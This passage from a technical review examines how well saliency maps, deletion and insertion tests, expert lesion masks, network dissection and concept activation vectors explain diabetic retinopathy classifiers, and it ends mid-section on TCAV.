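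*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the retraining test and ROAD both favour blurry maps. This is consistent with an experiment on small everyday images in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). Retrained networks lost no accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation were gone. These methods may do poorly because they remove scattered pixels and leave neighbours with nearly the same values. Grad-CAM did much better, but another method's map performed similarly once it was smoothed. Blur could also help Grad-CAM on retinal images, because removing a whole cell of its coarse grid removes a microaneurysm anywhere in that cell, so a good score would not mean that the map can show a doctor which spot mattered.

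If accuracy does not fall, the missing pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. The second is especially likely for DR. A network that can no longer learn from microaneurysms can learn from haemorrhages, since eyes with moderate disease often have both. Accuracy would then not fall even if the original network had relied on microaneurysms.

### Randomising the weights

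In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took a trained Inception-v3, the architecture that Gulshan and colleagues used for DR, and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

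Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's weights were randomised, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same, even when the whole network was random. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the values changed almost at once, but the outline of the object remained visible. A reader who sees only the strength of the colours could mistake such a map for a real explanation.

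In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until they had memorised randomly shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in the test image, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer.

If a saliency method fails these tests, that is strong evidence against using it to look for shortcuts, because a map that doesn't depend on the model's weights can't show what the model has learned. Passing is weak evidence for a method, because even a meaningless pattern computed from the weights would change when the weights do.

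Critics of the test argue that its result depends on the images used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version that uses images with several objects, and guided backpropagation passes that version. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to its outline, so similar maps are less surprising.

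### Why edges look convincing on a retina

Adebayo and colleagues use a network with a single layer of 3-by-3 filters to explain why outlines remain in the map after the weights are randomized. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there. At an edge, different units are active, so the map changes. Even random filters therefore produce a map that resembles the output of an edge detector.

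A saliency map that only traces edges can look especially plausible on a fundus photograph, because most of the retina is smooth and haemorrhages, exudates and microaneurysms stand out from it. An edge detector would highlight these lesions without any training. It would also highlight vessels and the rim of the optic disc, but a doctor who expects to see lesions may overlook that.

This may explain why Ayhan and colleagues recommend guided backpropagation as a starting point for retinal images, although it fails the randomisation test. They based the recommendation on agreement with expert-marked lesions and on patch deletion. A map of edges can do well on both if the network uses the lesions. It would be far less useful for a network that grades by colour cast, because the map could still highlight the lesions.

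However, Ayhan and colleagues also have evidence that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights. They made guided backpropagation maps for five networks with the same architecture, trained on different parts of the same data. For one photograph, two of the maps highlighted a cotton-wool spot and three did not. An edge detector would have produced the same map all five times. This is one example, and their colour scaling may have exaggerated the differences, but it suggests that the method's failure on everyday images may not fully apply to retinal networks.

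*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* describes a control that uses no classifier. It subtracts a heavily blurred copy of a mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small bright spots that stand out from their surroundings. On a retinal image, an equivalent filter for dark and bright spots would show how well a map could match the lesions without a network.

### Newer tests, on retinal models and elsewhere

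Recent work outside ophthalmology supports the older warning about saliency maps that do not depend on a model's weights. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compares Grad-CAM-style methods by whether the peak of the map falls on the object. LayerCAM scored highest among the existing methods, but its maps persisted after the classifier was randomised, so its high score is weak evidence that the maps explain the network.

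Researchers still use deletion and insertion for retinal models. *SAIL* (2026) applies both tests to classifiers of OCT scans and measures how much of the map lies within retinal tissue. The most informative results for DR come from Alghamdi and colleagues, who tested the attention maps built into their lesion detector. These maps are the weights the network uses to combine information from different cells, so they differ from heatmaps computed after training, but the tests work the same way.

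Alghamdi and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels, in twenty steps, with the average colour of the retina. For microaneurysms, the area under the deletion curve was about 0.50 on DDR and 0.48 on TJDR, another Chinese collection. They then compared versions of the detector trained with and without an extra penalty that pulls each map towards the marked lesions. In both collections, deletion lowered the score more for the version trained with the penalty, across all four lesion types, and the difference was significant in five of the eight comparisons.

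The insertion test gave partly different results. For hard exudates, and for haemorrhages on the DDR dataset, the version without the penalty had the higher insertion score, although its maps were worse at locating the lesions. The first 10% of pixels restored using its maps covered 56% to 81% of the lesion area, compared with 82% to 94% for the version with the penalty. Up to 24% of the pixels restored using its maps were outside the retina, compared with about 1% for the version with the penalty.

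For hard exudates, part of the reason is that the version without the penalty already gave the blurred photograph a higher score before the test restored any pixels. This confirms for DR what the older studies found on everyday images, that a map's score depends partly on what the software replaces the missing pixels with, so a high insertion score alone does not show that a map has found the lesion.

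## Saliency maps compared with lesions marked by experts

Deletion and insertion tests check a heatmap against the network's behavior. Researchers can also compare the heatmap with lesions that specialists have outlined by hand, which measures its plausibility. A poor match can come from the network, the heatmap method or the outlines.

### Collections with marked lesions

Most of these collections have outlines, or masks, of four lesion types: microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates and soft exudates (cotton-wool spots).

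| Collection | Photographs with marks | Origin | What the experts marked | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDRiD | 81 | India, dilated pupils, 50-degree Kowa camera | Four lesion types and the optic disc | Two retina specialists drew and reviewed the outlines |
| DIARETDB1 | 89 | Kuopio, Finland, 50-degree Zeiss camera | Four lesion types | Four doctors worked independently and rated their confidence |
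| e-ophtha | 381 for microaneurysms, 82 for exudates | France | Microaneurysms or exudates | By hand |
| DDR | 757 | China | Four lesion types | Experts corrected outlines drawn by software |
| MAPLES-DR | 198, from Messidor | France | Four lesion types and normal structures | Experts corrected outlines drawn by software |

All 81 IDRiD photographs contain microaneurysms and hard exudates, so they can't be used to test heatmaps on healthy eyes. The e-ophtha collection can, because 233 of its 381 microaneurysm photographs come from healthy eyes. IDRiD, DDR and e-ophtha have no outlines of new vessels or intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA), so a heatmap that correctly highlights new vessels in an eye with proliferative retinopathy will score lower against their outlines.

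The outlines also contain mistakes. Alghamdi and colleagues cite an independent review of IDRiD that increased the marked area of hard exudates by about half and removed artefacts labelled as haemorrhages.

Four doctors marked the lesions in DIARETDB1, and researchers must combine their marks before scoring anything against them. *Constructing Benchmark Databases and Protocols for Medical Image Analysis* (Kauppi, Kämäräinen and colleagues, 2013) describes averaging the doctors' confidence at each pixel and keeping the pixels whose average is above a threshold, originally 0.75. If three doctors are certain that a spot is a microaneurysm and the fourth leaves it unmarked, the average is exactly 0.75, so the spot doesn't count.

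Kauppi and colleagues later looked for the threshold that made the combined marks agree best with the four doctors' individual marks. It was 0.60 for haemorrhages but only 0.10 for microaneurysms, which one confident doctor is enough to reach. Whether a heatmap is right about a microaneurysm could therefore depend on the threshold used.

### How often specialists mark the same lesions

In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) measured how much such marks vary between people. Three senior retina specialists outlined the four lesion types by hand on 51 photographs from MAPLES-DR, most of which showed mild disease. Of all the lesions they marked, 38% were marked by only one specialist.

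The team measured the overlap between two specialists' markings by dividing the number of pixels both marked by the number either marked. The average overlap was 0.16, but it rose to 0.47 when the team kept only lesions that at least two specialists had found. The higher figure measures how well specialists agree on a lesion's outline once they agree that the lesion is there.

| Lesion type | Found by all three specialists | Overlap of outlines, where two found the lesion |
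|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 10% | 0.40 |
| Haemorrhages | 35% | 0.54 |
| Hard exudates | 57% | 0.45 |
| Microaneurysms and haemorrhages as one type | 52% | |

Much of the disagreement over red lesions is about what to call them. When two specialists marked the same red spot, they gave it the same name only 51% of the time. One of the three specialists called most red lesions haemorrhages, while the other two called most of them microaneurysms. Two of the specialists later reviewed the disputed spots together and still couldn't agree.

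Several of the marked "microaneurysms" were dust on the camera lens, which appeared at the same coordinates in different patients' photographs. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues found 1,767 such specks in 638 Messidor photographs.

The low overlap for microaneurysms is almost entirely due to their small size. The centres of two outlines of the same microaneurysm were on average 4 pixels apart, about a third of its diameter. Two circles 12 pixels across with centres 4 pixels apart share 66 pixels out of a combined 160, an overlap of 0.41. Two specialists can therefore identify the same lesion and still get a low overlap score.

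Disagreement between specialists limits how closely any heatmap can match their marks. A heatmap that reproduced one specialist's marks exactly would have an average overlap of only 0.16 with another's. The limit is probably higher on IDRiD, where disease is more advanced, because the specialists agreed better on haemorrhages and exudates in eyes with more severe disease.

Experts agree more when they start from outlines drawn by software. In a second phase, one of the specialists and two junior colleagues corrected a network's outlines on 16 of the photographs, and the average overlap rose to 0.71. But 90% of the lesions in the corrected versions came directly from the network. DDR and MAPLES-DR were built in a similar way, so scoring a heatmap against them partly compares it with another network's output.

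The three specialists agreed more closely on the grade than on the lesions. Their agreement was 0.92 when they graded the photographs by eye and 0.74 when software applied the grading rules to their lesion outlines, where 1 is perfect agreement. People can therefore reach the same grade while marking different lesions, so a network that matches the specialists' grade but highlights different lesions is not necessarily using the wrong evidence.

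### Ten heatmap methods on IDRiD

Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, trained three convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3) to grade DR on Kaggle EyePACS. They applied ten heatmap methods to each network and compared the maps with the IDRiD outlines, using 54 photographs for the main comparison and keeping 27 to check the best performer.

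Their agreement score works on a coarse grid. Software divides the photograph into 10 by 10 cells, adds up the heatmap values in each cell and picks the 15 highest cells. It does the same for the lesion pixels that the experts marked. The score is the share of the experts' top cells that are also among the heatmap's:

score = (cells in both top-15 lists) / min(15, number of cells with any marked lesion)

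On the two best photographs, the heatmap's top 15 cells included 11 of the experts' top 15, a score of 11/15 = 0.73. If the experts had marked lesions in only six cells and the heatmap's top 15 included all six, the score would be 1, even though the other nine had no marked lesion.

Averaged over the 54 photographs, the 30 combinations of network and method scored between 0.21 and 0.51, with VGG16 and Grad-CAM scoring highest. All 30 did significantly better than a random heatmap, but that is an easy standard. A random map picks 15 of 100 cells, so on average it finds 15% of the lesion cells and scores 0.15. Picking the 15 cells at random from inside the retina would raise the score to about 0.19 if the retinal disc fills a square frame, because the disc then covers the area of about 79 cells. The weakest combination scored only slightly higher, at 0.21.

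InceptionV3 was the most accurate network, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.82 against 0.79 for the other two. However, VGG16's maps scored higher for plausibility than those of both other networks with most heatmap methods, usually by 0.05 to 0.1.

#### The microaneurysm weight

Microaneurysms make up 1% of the marked pixels in IDRiD, while haemorrhages make up 47%. Without a correction, microaneurysms would hardly affect which cells rank highest. Van Craenendonck and colleagues therefore multiplied each microaneurysm pixel by 46.97, each soft exudate pixel by 5.77 and each hard exudate pixel by 1.05. A 20-pixel microaneurysm then counts as much as a 939-pixel haemorrhage.

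This makes clinical sense because microaneurysms define early disease, but it gives the most influence to the marks on which specialists agree least. One speck of dust labelled as a microaneurysm could move a cell into the experts' top 15 and displace a cell containing a real haemorrhage.

The team also scored each lesion type separately, without weights. The best combination of network and saliency method reached 0.42 for microaneurysms (ResNet50 with guided backpropagation) but only 0.29 for soft exudates (ResNet50 with SmoothGrad). VGG16 with Grad-CAM was best for haemorrhages and hard exudates. The microaneurysm score doesn't mean that the maps located individual microaneurysms, because each cell spans about 1.5 mm of retina and often contains several kinds of lesion. A map that highlights a haemorrhage can therefore also score for the microaneurysm beside it.

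#### Choosing the Grad-CAM layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer. Van Craenendonck and colleagues tried every layer on the 54 photographs and kept the one whose maps agreed best with the experts. They chose among 16 versions of layer-wise relevance propagation the same way. They did not tune the other eight methods, so the ranking favours these two.

The winning combination scored 0.48 on the 27 held-out photographs, compared with 0.51 on the 54 used for tuning, so tuning inflated the score only slightly. But choosing a layer by its agreement with experts selects for plausibility, and that layer may not best explain the network's output.

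Van Craenendonck and colleagues note that their results seem to contradict those of Hooker and colleagues, who removed pixels, retrained the networks and found most heatmap methods no better than random. Both results can be true, because a map may highlight lesions more often than chance and still fail to identify the pixels that a network's accuracy depends on.

### Why guided backpropagation did well

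Ayhan and colleagues also used the 81 IDRiD photographs, but their networks were trained only to detect whether DR was present. They averaged the heatmaps from five copies of each architecture, and the averaged heatmap covered more lesions than any single one.

They measured the mismatch between a heatmap R and the experts' mask S with the Dice loss, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap:

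D = 1 − 2 Σ R_i S_i / (Σ R_i² + Σ S_i²)

The same margin of error gives a higher Dice loss for a small lesion than for a large one. Suppose a map highlights a microaneurysm 5 pixels across and a margin of 2 pixels around it. The expert's mask covers about 20 pixels and the map about 64, so the loss is 1 − 2 × 20 / (64 + 20) = 0.52, even though the map is centred exactly on the lesion. The same margin around a haemorrhage 50 pixels across gives a loss of 0.08.

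Raw heatmaps were too sparse to read, so Ayhan and colleagues enlarged the highlighted areas, choosing for each method and network the amount of enlargement that best matched the masks. Tuning every method makes the comparison fairer than tuning only some, but all the scores are the best obtainable on these photographs.

Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad matched the masks equally well, and both beat the other 12 methods. But guided backpropagation mostly highlighted microaneurysms and haemorrhages, while SmoothGrad often highlighted vessels and caught fewer lesions. Maps with similar overlap scores can therefore differ in ways that a doctor would notice at once.

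#### Expert masks used as heatmaps

Ayhan and colleagues also ran their patch-deletion test with the experts' masks instead of heatmaps, removing patches starting with those that had the most pixels marked as lesions.

Removing the regions highlighted by guided backpropagation lowered the score most, though not significantly more than removing those in the expert masks. SmoothGrad ranked last of the 14 methods and did better only than random removal, even though it had tied for first on overlap. Agreement with experts was therefore a poor guide to which regions affected the network.

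The test was coarse because the comparison was made after ten steps, when noise covered 40 of the 64 patches. It can separate a good map from a poor one but can't show that guided backpropagation identified the particular lesions the network used.

Guided backpropagation may match lesion masks well mainly because its maps are sharp and trace edges, which would help even if the maps did not reflect what the classifier relied on. Neither IDRiD study can rule this out, because both used only random maps as a baseline, not maps from an untrained network or a simple spot filter.

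The choice of network also matters. On EfficientNet, a newer architecture, guided backpropagation was no longer clearly better than the other methods. It relies on units that replace negative values with zero, and EfficientNet uses a different rule. The good results of guided backpropagation on ResNet50 and InceptionV3 therefore don't justify using it on every network.

The maps from these networks also missed many lesions, including some very large haemorrhages. This isn't necessarily an error, because a network that only has to decide whether an eye has any DR can do so from a few clear microaneurysms, while the masks include every lesion the experts saw. Ayhan and colleagues advise against using saliency maps to locate all the lesions in an eye.

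### A lesion detector trained without lesion marks

An early study by Quellec and colleagues got more encouraging results by changing the network to produce better heatmaps. They trained networks to detect referable DR on Kaggle EyePACS images with no lesions marked, then used the networks' heatmaps to detect lesions in DIARETDB1.

They changed the ordinary gradient map in two ways. They multiplied all three colour values of a pixel by the same factor m and measured how the score f responded:

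π = |∂f / ∂m|

Keeping the pixel's hue fixed reduces false highlights on dust. The training loss also includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in a similar gradient map. To lower this penalty, the network has to depend on fewer pixels, which reduces the false highlights around real lesions.

The table shows how the penalty's weight affects one of their networks. The lesion score summarises the share of marked lesions found as the number of false alarms per photograph rises from 0 to 10.

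| Weight of the penalty | AUC for referable DR | Lesion score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.948 | 0.499 |
| 0.0001 | 0.948 | 0.543 |
| 0.001 | 0.947 | 0.600 |
| 0.01 | 0.546 | 0.375 |

With the penalty weighted at 0.001, the maps matched the lesions much better and the network was almost exactly as accurate as before. At 0.01, the penalty dominated the training and the network could hardly detect disease.

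The detector also outperformed earlier ones at deciding which photographs contained each type of lesion, although those had been trained on marked lesions. This is good evidence that a network can learn to respond to lesions from grades alone. However, different lesions were detected best at different points in training. For one network, maps were best for hard exudates after 4,000 training steps and for haemorrhages after 244,000. Quellec and colleagues still needed marked lesions to choose these points, which they did on 90% of the DIARETDB1 photographs before testing on the remaining 10%, in rotation.

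The detector produced many false alarms, particularly for microaneurysms. Quellec and colleagues attribute this to the doctors having outlined mainly the most obvious lesions, while a screening network also has to find subtle ones. That is plausible, since specialists mark few of the same microaneurysms, but the comparison with DIARETDB1 can't confirm it.

### Training attention on the marks

A more direct approach is to train the network to put its attention on the marked lesions, as Alghamdi and colleagues did with the penalty on their detector's attention maps. Each lesion type has its own map, with weights that add up to 1 over a 32-by-32 grid, and the penalty grows as the map departs from the mask:

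loss = detection loss + 0.3 · Σ m_i · ln(m_i / a_i)

Here a_i is the attention on cell i, and m_i is the fraction of the mask in that cell. The penalty is an average over the lesion types present. If a lesion occupies two cells equally, each has m = 0.5. A map with 0.4 of its attention on each cell has a penalty of ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22, and one with 0.01 on each has a penalty of 3.9.

The team trained four copies of the detector with the penalty and four without. The table gives the average AUC for detecting each lesion type, then an AUC for the attention map. The second AUC is the chance that a marked pixel gets more attention than an unmarked pixel of the retina. Each cell gives the result without the penalty, then with it. TJDR is another Chinese collection with lesion masks.

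| Lesion | DDR: detection | DDR: attention | TJDR: detection | TJDR: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 0.567 → 0.584 | 0.777 → 0.952 | 0.906 → 0.906 | 0.751 → 0.949 |
| Haemorrhages | 0.938 → 0.938 | 0.780 → 0.948 | 0.861 → 0.925 | 0.815 → 0.992 |
| Hard exudates | 0.909 → 0.926 | 0.933 → 0.979 | 0.859 → 0.896 | 0.917 → 0.982 |
| Soft exudates | 0.799 → 0.814 | 0.873 → 0.990 | 0.803 → 0.832 | 0.800 → 0.996 |

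The penalty improved the maps far more than it improved detection. For microaneurysms in TJDR, the detector was equally accurate with and without the penalty, although the penalty shifted its attention. Without the penalty, the attention AUC varied widely between copies of the detector that found microaneurysms about equally well. A detector's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its attention will be on lesions.

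An attention map can have an AUC of 0.95 and still locate microaneurysms imprecisely. Microaneurysms cover about 0.027% of a typical DDR photograph that contains them. If 5% of the retina gets more attention than a marked pixel, that area is more than 100 times larger than all the microaneurysms together. The team also trained a U-Net, a standard network for outlining structures, on the same masks. It traced microaneurysms far more precisely but was slightly worse at deciding whether a lesion was present, with an average AUC of 0.853 against 0.876.

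Masks are expensive, so the number this method needs matters. When Alghamdi and colleagues removed the masks from half of the 832 training photographs, leaving those photographs with only labels listing which lesions were present, neither detection nor the attention maps changed much.

The agreement with masks is partly circular because the team trained the maps on masks of the same kind. The deletion test is better evidence, and it also favoured the version trained with the penalty. However, the detector's Transformer mixes information between cells before the attention step, so a cell over a lesion can also carry information from elsewhere in the eye.

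The penalty can also draw attention to the wrong lesion. When photographs lacked one lesion type but had others, 1.6% to 5.9% of the attention for the missing type fell on the other lesions, compared with 0.2% to 2.3% without the penalty. Some of these apparent errors may come from the masks, because experts often disagree about whether a red dot is a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

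When a network classifies a photograph as referable, the heatmap may highlight a patch where the experts marked nothing. The network may be using a feature other than the marked lesions, such as a change in the vessels or a camera artefact. Alternatively, the heatmap may not accurately show what the network used, or the experts may have missed a real lesion. An agreement score falls by the same amount in all three cases.

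Van Craenendonck and colleagues compared several heatmap methods on one network. Because the network and the expert masks stayed the same, any difference in score must come from the methods. But this doesn't establish which map correctly shows what the network used, because the method that agrees best with experts may simply favour structures that look like lesions.

Researchers can test a heatmap directly by adding a known cue to the training images. Zang and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier on scans in which rectangles marked every referable case. If a network is shown to depend on such a cue and the heatmap doesn't highlight it, the heatmap is wrong. Missing lesion marks can't explain the failure, because the researchers know where they put the cue.

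Erasing the marked lesions tests the network without using a heatmap. If the score stays high, the network must be responding to something outside the marks. Ayhan and colleagues saw signs of this in OCT scans of another eye disease, neovascular macular degeneration. After noise covered the fluid marked by experts, removing more patches in the experts' order lowered the score no more than removing them at random, but removing patches in the heatmaps' order kept lowering it. The team concluded that the networks were also using unmarked features of the fovea. In the DR photographs, the patches were too large and the lesions too widespread to show such a difference.

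Erasing the lesions can't tell an unmarked lesion from some other feature. For that, specialists have to look again at the highlighted patch, ideally without knowing what the network concluded. Several specialists are better than one, and angiography or OCT can settle cases that a colour photograph can't. Combining this second look with erasure of the patch separates most of the possibilities:

| When researchers erase the highlighted patch | Specialists find a lesion there | Specialists find no lesion |
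|---|---|---|
| The score falls | The original marks were incomplete | The network uses another feature, or has mistaken something for a lesion |
| The score stays the same | The heatmap is wrong, or other lesions keep the score high | The heatmap is wrong, or other evidence keeps the score high |

Researchers would have to fill the erased patch with realistic healthy retina. They could reduce the uncertainty in the bottom row by using eyes with only one or two lesions, because little else in those eyes can keep the score high. IDRiD is poorly suited to this, because only one of the 54 photographs in the main comparison by Van Craenendonck and colleagues showed mild disease. MAPLES-DR would be better, since 37 of the 51 photographs that the three specialists marked showed mild disease.

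## Internal units and concepts compared with clinical signs

A heatmap shows which parts of a photograph influenced the grade, but not what the network detected there. If the map highlights a patch with a microaneurysm beside a vessel, either could have raised the score. To find out which, researchers can check whether particular units, or combinations of units, respond to clinical signs. Few have done this for DR, and the standard method for studying units works badly for microaneurysms, the smallest DR lesions.

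### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested each unit as if it were a program for outlining one kind of object. They started with a collection of everyday photographs in which people had outlined many concepts, such as dogs, lamps and stripes. Their software runs the collection through the network, records the map of each unit k, and finds the threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It then enlarges each map to the size of the photograph by interpolation and keeps the pixels at or above T_k. This gives a mask M_k(x) for photograph x, which the software compares with the human outline L_c(x) of concept c:

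IoU = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The score is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the unit's mask and the concept's mask divided by the number in either. Both counts cover all the photographs, so each pair of unit and concept gets one score between 0 and 1. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector of a concept if the score is above 0.04. Examples on their project page range from 0.058 to 0.293, and the lowest and highest scores both belong to units that respond to trains.

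*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that nobody has explained the choice. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors in every network but leave the ranking of the networks stable. A stable ranking is enough for comparing networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular unit detects microaneurysms.

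"Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations" also tested whether individual units are the right thing to study. It replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random mixtures of those units. The mixtures carry the same information, so a network can classify just as well with them, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with individual units.

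### A perfect microaneurysm detector fails the test

A typical microaneurysm covers about 20 pixels of a 1024 × 1024-pixel photograph. In a layer with a 32 × 32 grid, each cell corresponds to 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels of that photograph. A unit that responds only in the cell containing the microaneurysm therefore has an enlarged mask of 1,024 pixels and scores 20/1,024 ≈ 0.02, half the cut-off.

| Lesion | Pixels in the lesion | Cells that respond | IoU of a perfect detector |
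|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysm, 5 pixels across | 20 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Microaneurysm at the ETDRS size limit, 9.6 pixels across | 72 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Haemorrhage, 50 pixels across | 1,963 | 4 to 9 | 0.21 to 0.48 |

A lesion inside one cell must cover at least 41 pixels, or be about 7 pixels across, for a perfect detector to reach the usual cut-off of 0.04. A dissection with this cut-off could therefore find units for haemorrhages but none for microaneurysms, even in a network that detects both equally well.

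Smooth interpolation doesn't solve the problem. It turns the responding cell into a rounded blob centred on the cell, and the smaller the blob, the more often it misses the lesion. If the lesion can be anywhere in the cell, the score over many photographs stays at or below about 0.02.

A finer grid would help, but the 0.5% rule would still limit the score. In DDR, microaneurysms cover about 0.027% of a typical photograph that contains them. If the whole collection is like this, the unit's mask covers about 19 times the area of the lesions, so even a unit with a separate output for every pixel could not score above 0.027/0.5 = 0.054.

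### Measures that suit small lesions

One remedy is to shrink the experts' mask instead of enlarging the unit's map. Software marks a cell of the mask as positive if it contains any part of a lesion, then compares the mask with the map cell by cell. The perfect detector in the example scores 1 under this method.

Another is to ignore position and use the unit's peak response, the largest value anywhere in its map:

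m_k(x) = max over (i, j) of a_k(i, j)

Researchers can take the peak value of the activation map for each photograph and calculate an AUC for how well these peaks separate photographs with microaneurysms from those without. Averaging over the whole map would dilute the response to a single lesion.

The peak can mislead when lesions occur together. Suppose a unit responds only to haemorrhages, and 90 of 100 photographs with microaneurysms also contain haemorrhages. Compared with 100 healthy photographs, the unit has an AUC of 0.95 for microaneurysms, although it doesn't detect them. If every photograph in both groups contains haemorrhages, its AUC falls to 0.5. A fair test for microaneurysms therefore needs photographs that have haemorrhages but no microaneurysms, and experts often disagree about which photographs those are.

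Searching many units also turns up some that score well by chance. With 40 photographs on each side, a unit that responds at random has an AUC of 0.5, give or take 0.065. The best of 448 such units would reach about 0.7. Researchers should pick the unit on one set of photographs and report its score on another.

A unit may also respond to something that no single label describes. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a search for the logical combination of concepts with the highest IoU. For DR, an obvious candidate is "microaneurysm or small haemorrhage". Even ophthalmologists can't reliably tell these apart, so a unit that responds to any small red dot may be the most one can expect.

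### Four networks that agree on the grade

*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) dissects networks for chest X-rays, and *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* dissects networks for brain tumours. There seems to be no published dissection of a DR classifier, for red dots or any other lesion. The nearest work compares whole heatmaps or traces activity back from the last layers.

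In a 2021 comparison, researchers trained Inception-v3, ResNet50, InceptionResNet and Xception on the Kaggle EyePACS dataset. The four networks graded DR about equally well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.98. The researchers then made Grad-CAM maps, which reflect whole layers rather than single units, for the 89 photographs in DIARETDB1. They turned each map into a mask and measured its overlap (IoU) with lesions, vessels, the optic disc and the rest of the retina.

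Up to 70% of the image features that the networks picked up differed between networks. Xception was the most accurate, at 95%, but its maps missed about 60% of the lesions in each photograph, while ResNet50's maps mostly missed less than 20%. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two networks use the same image features. Some of the difference could be noise, because this team trained only one copy of each architecture, and Ayhan and colleagues found that heatmaps differed between copies of a single architecture.

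The team also concluded that areas without lesions dominated the networks' decisions, because the IoU reached 0.75 for those areas and only about 0.12 for lesions. That doesn't follow, because a larger area can have a higher IoU just because of its size. If lesions cover 2% of the retina and a map highlights a random half of the retina, the IoU is 0.49 with the healthy area and 0.02 with the lesions.

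### Lesion descriptors from activated neurons

In *Pathological Evidence Exploration in Deep Retinal Image Diagnosis*, Niu, Gu and colleagues (2018) tried to draw what a DR network had detected. They used o_O, a top-three entry in the 2015 Kaggle competition, which reduces each photograph to 1,024 numbers before grading it. A second classifier, a random forest, could predict the grade equally well from six of those numbers. This doesn't show that o_O itself uses only those six, because many of the others may carry the same information.

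The team traced the six numbers back to the pixels and cut out the patches where the activity was strongest. For each patch, they stored the network's activations, which they call a pathological descriptor. They then trained a generator, a network that produces images, to create a retinal image around a given drawing of vessels. The training loss was lower when the generated images produced the same activations in o_O as the stored patches.

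The generated images contained plausible microaneurysms, but the hard exudates had visible flaws. Five ophthalmologists scored 560 images from this generator and an earlier one without knowing which generator had made each image. The lesions were more realistic than the earlier method's but still not convincing, averaging 3.37 against 2.53 for realism on a scale from 1 to 10.

One of the descriptors produced laser scars. Their appearance came from o_O's activations, so the network must encode them in some detail. This is direct evidence that a DR network trained only on grades can pick up a trace of treatment, though it does not show whether the network's grade depends on the scars.

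When the team added more microaneurysms to the generated images, o_O's severity score rose, which they consider consistent with medical practice. The rise fits the ICDR scale only up to the mild grade, because an eye with only microaneurysms is graded mild, however many it has.

*Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Detection and Retinal Image Generation* (Niu, Gu and colleagues, 2021) made the descriptors an input to the generator, so the team could move, copy or delete individual lesions without retraining. With no descriptors, the generator produced retinas almost free of lesions. When the team used up to five times the original number, the o_O network's severity score rose again. This test is partly circular, because the training loss also rewarded the generator for images that o_O graded like the originals. A better test would use a separate network, or ophthalmologists who grade the images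 without knowing how many lesions the team had added.

Surprisingly, the activity traced back to the pixels skipped very large haemorrhages and exudates, and the generator left them out too. Niu and colleagues conclude that o_O can predict severity without detecting these lesions, since microaneurysms are enough for a diagnosis. But an eye with large haemorrhages has at least moderate retinopathy, so o_O would need some other cue to grade it correctly. The omission may also come from the tracing method, which, like guided backpropagation, discards negative values on the way back and so may miss the inside of a large uniform area.

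### Responding to a lesion and changing the grade

A unit can respond perfectly to microaneurysms without affecting the grade. In an ordinary classifier, a unit adds its average output times its final weight to the raw score. If units A and B both respond to every microaneurysm in a photograph with an average output of 0.02, but A has a weight of 0.1 and B has a weight of 50, then A adds 0.002 to the score and B adds 1.0. Dissection would give both units the same IoU despite this difference.

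If the photograph's raw score is 0.4, the network gives a 60% probability of referable disease. Ablating unit A (setting it to zero) has no visible effect, but ablating unit B lowers the probability to 35%. With a threshold of 50%, the patient would no longer get a referral.

Ablation can also miss a unit that matters. If a third unit, C, has the same output and weight as B, the raw score is 1.4 and the probability is 80%. Removing either B or C lowers the probability to 60%, which is still a referral, while removing both lowers it to 35%. Researchers therefore need to remove groups of similar units and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen units.

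Removing a DR classifier's microaneurysm units (ablation) should change many mild grades to "no retinopathy" but leave eyes with new vessels graded as proliferative. If the proliferative grades change too, the units probably carry something more general, such as contrast or the overall amount of disease. Bau and colleagues studied the causal role of units in 2020, but no such experiment on a DR classifier appears to have been published.

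### Concept activation vectors

A network may also represent a lesion by a combination of units. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to look for such combinations, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Researchers collect photographs that contain a concept, such as microaneurysms, and others that don't. They run both sets through the network, record the outputs of one layer, and train a linear classifier on these outputs to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector, v_C, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary.

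They then calculate how much the raw score h_k for grade k would change if the layer's outputs f(x) moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v_C

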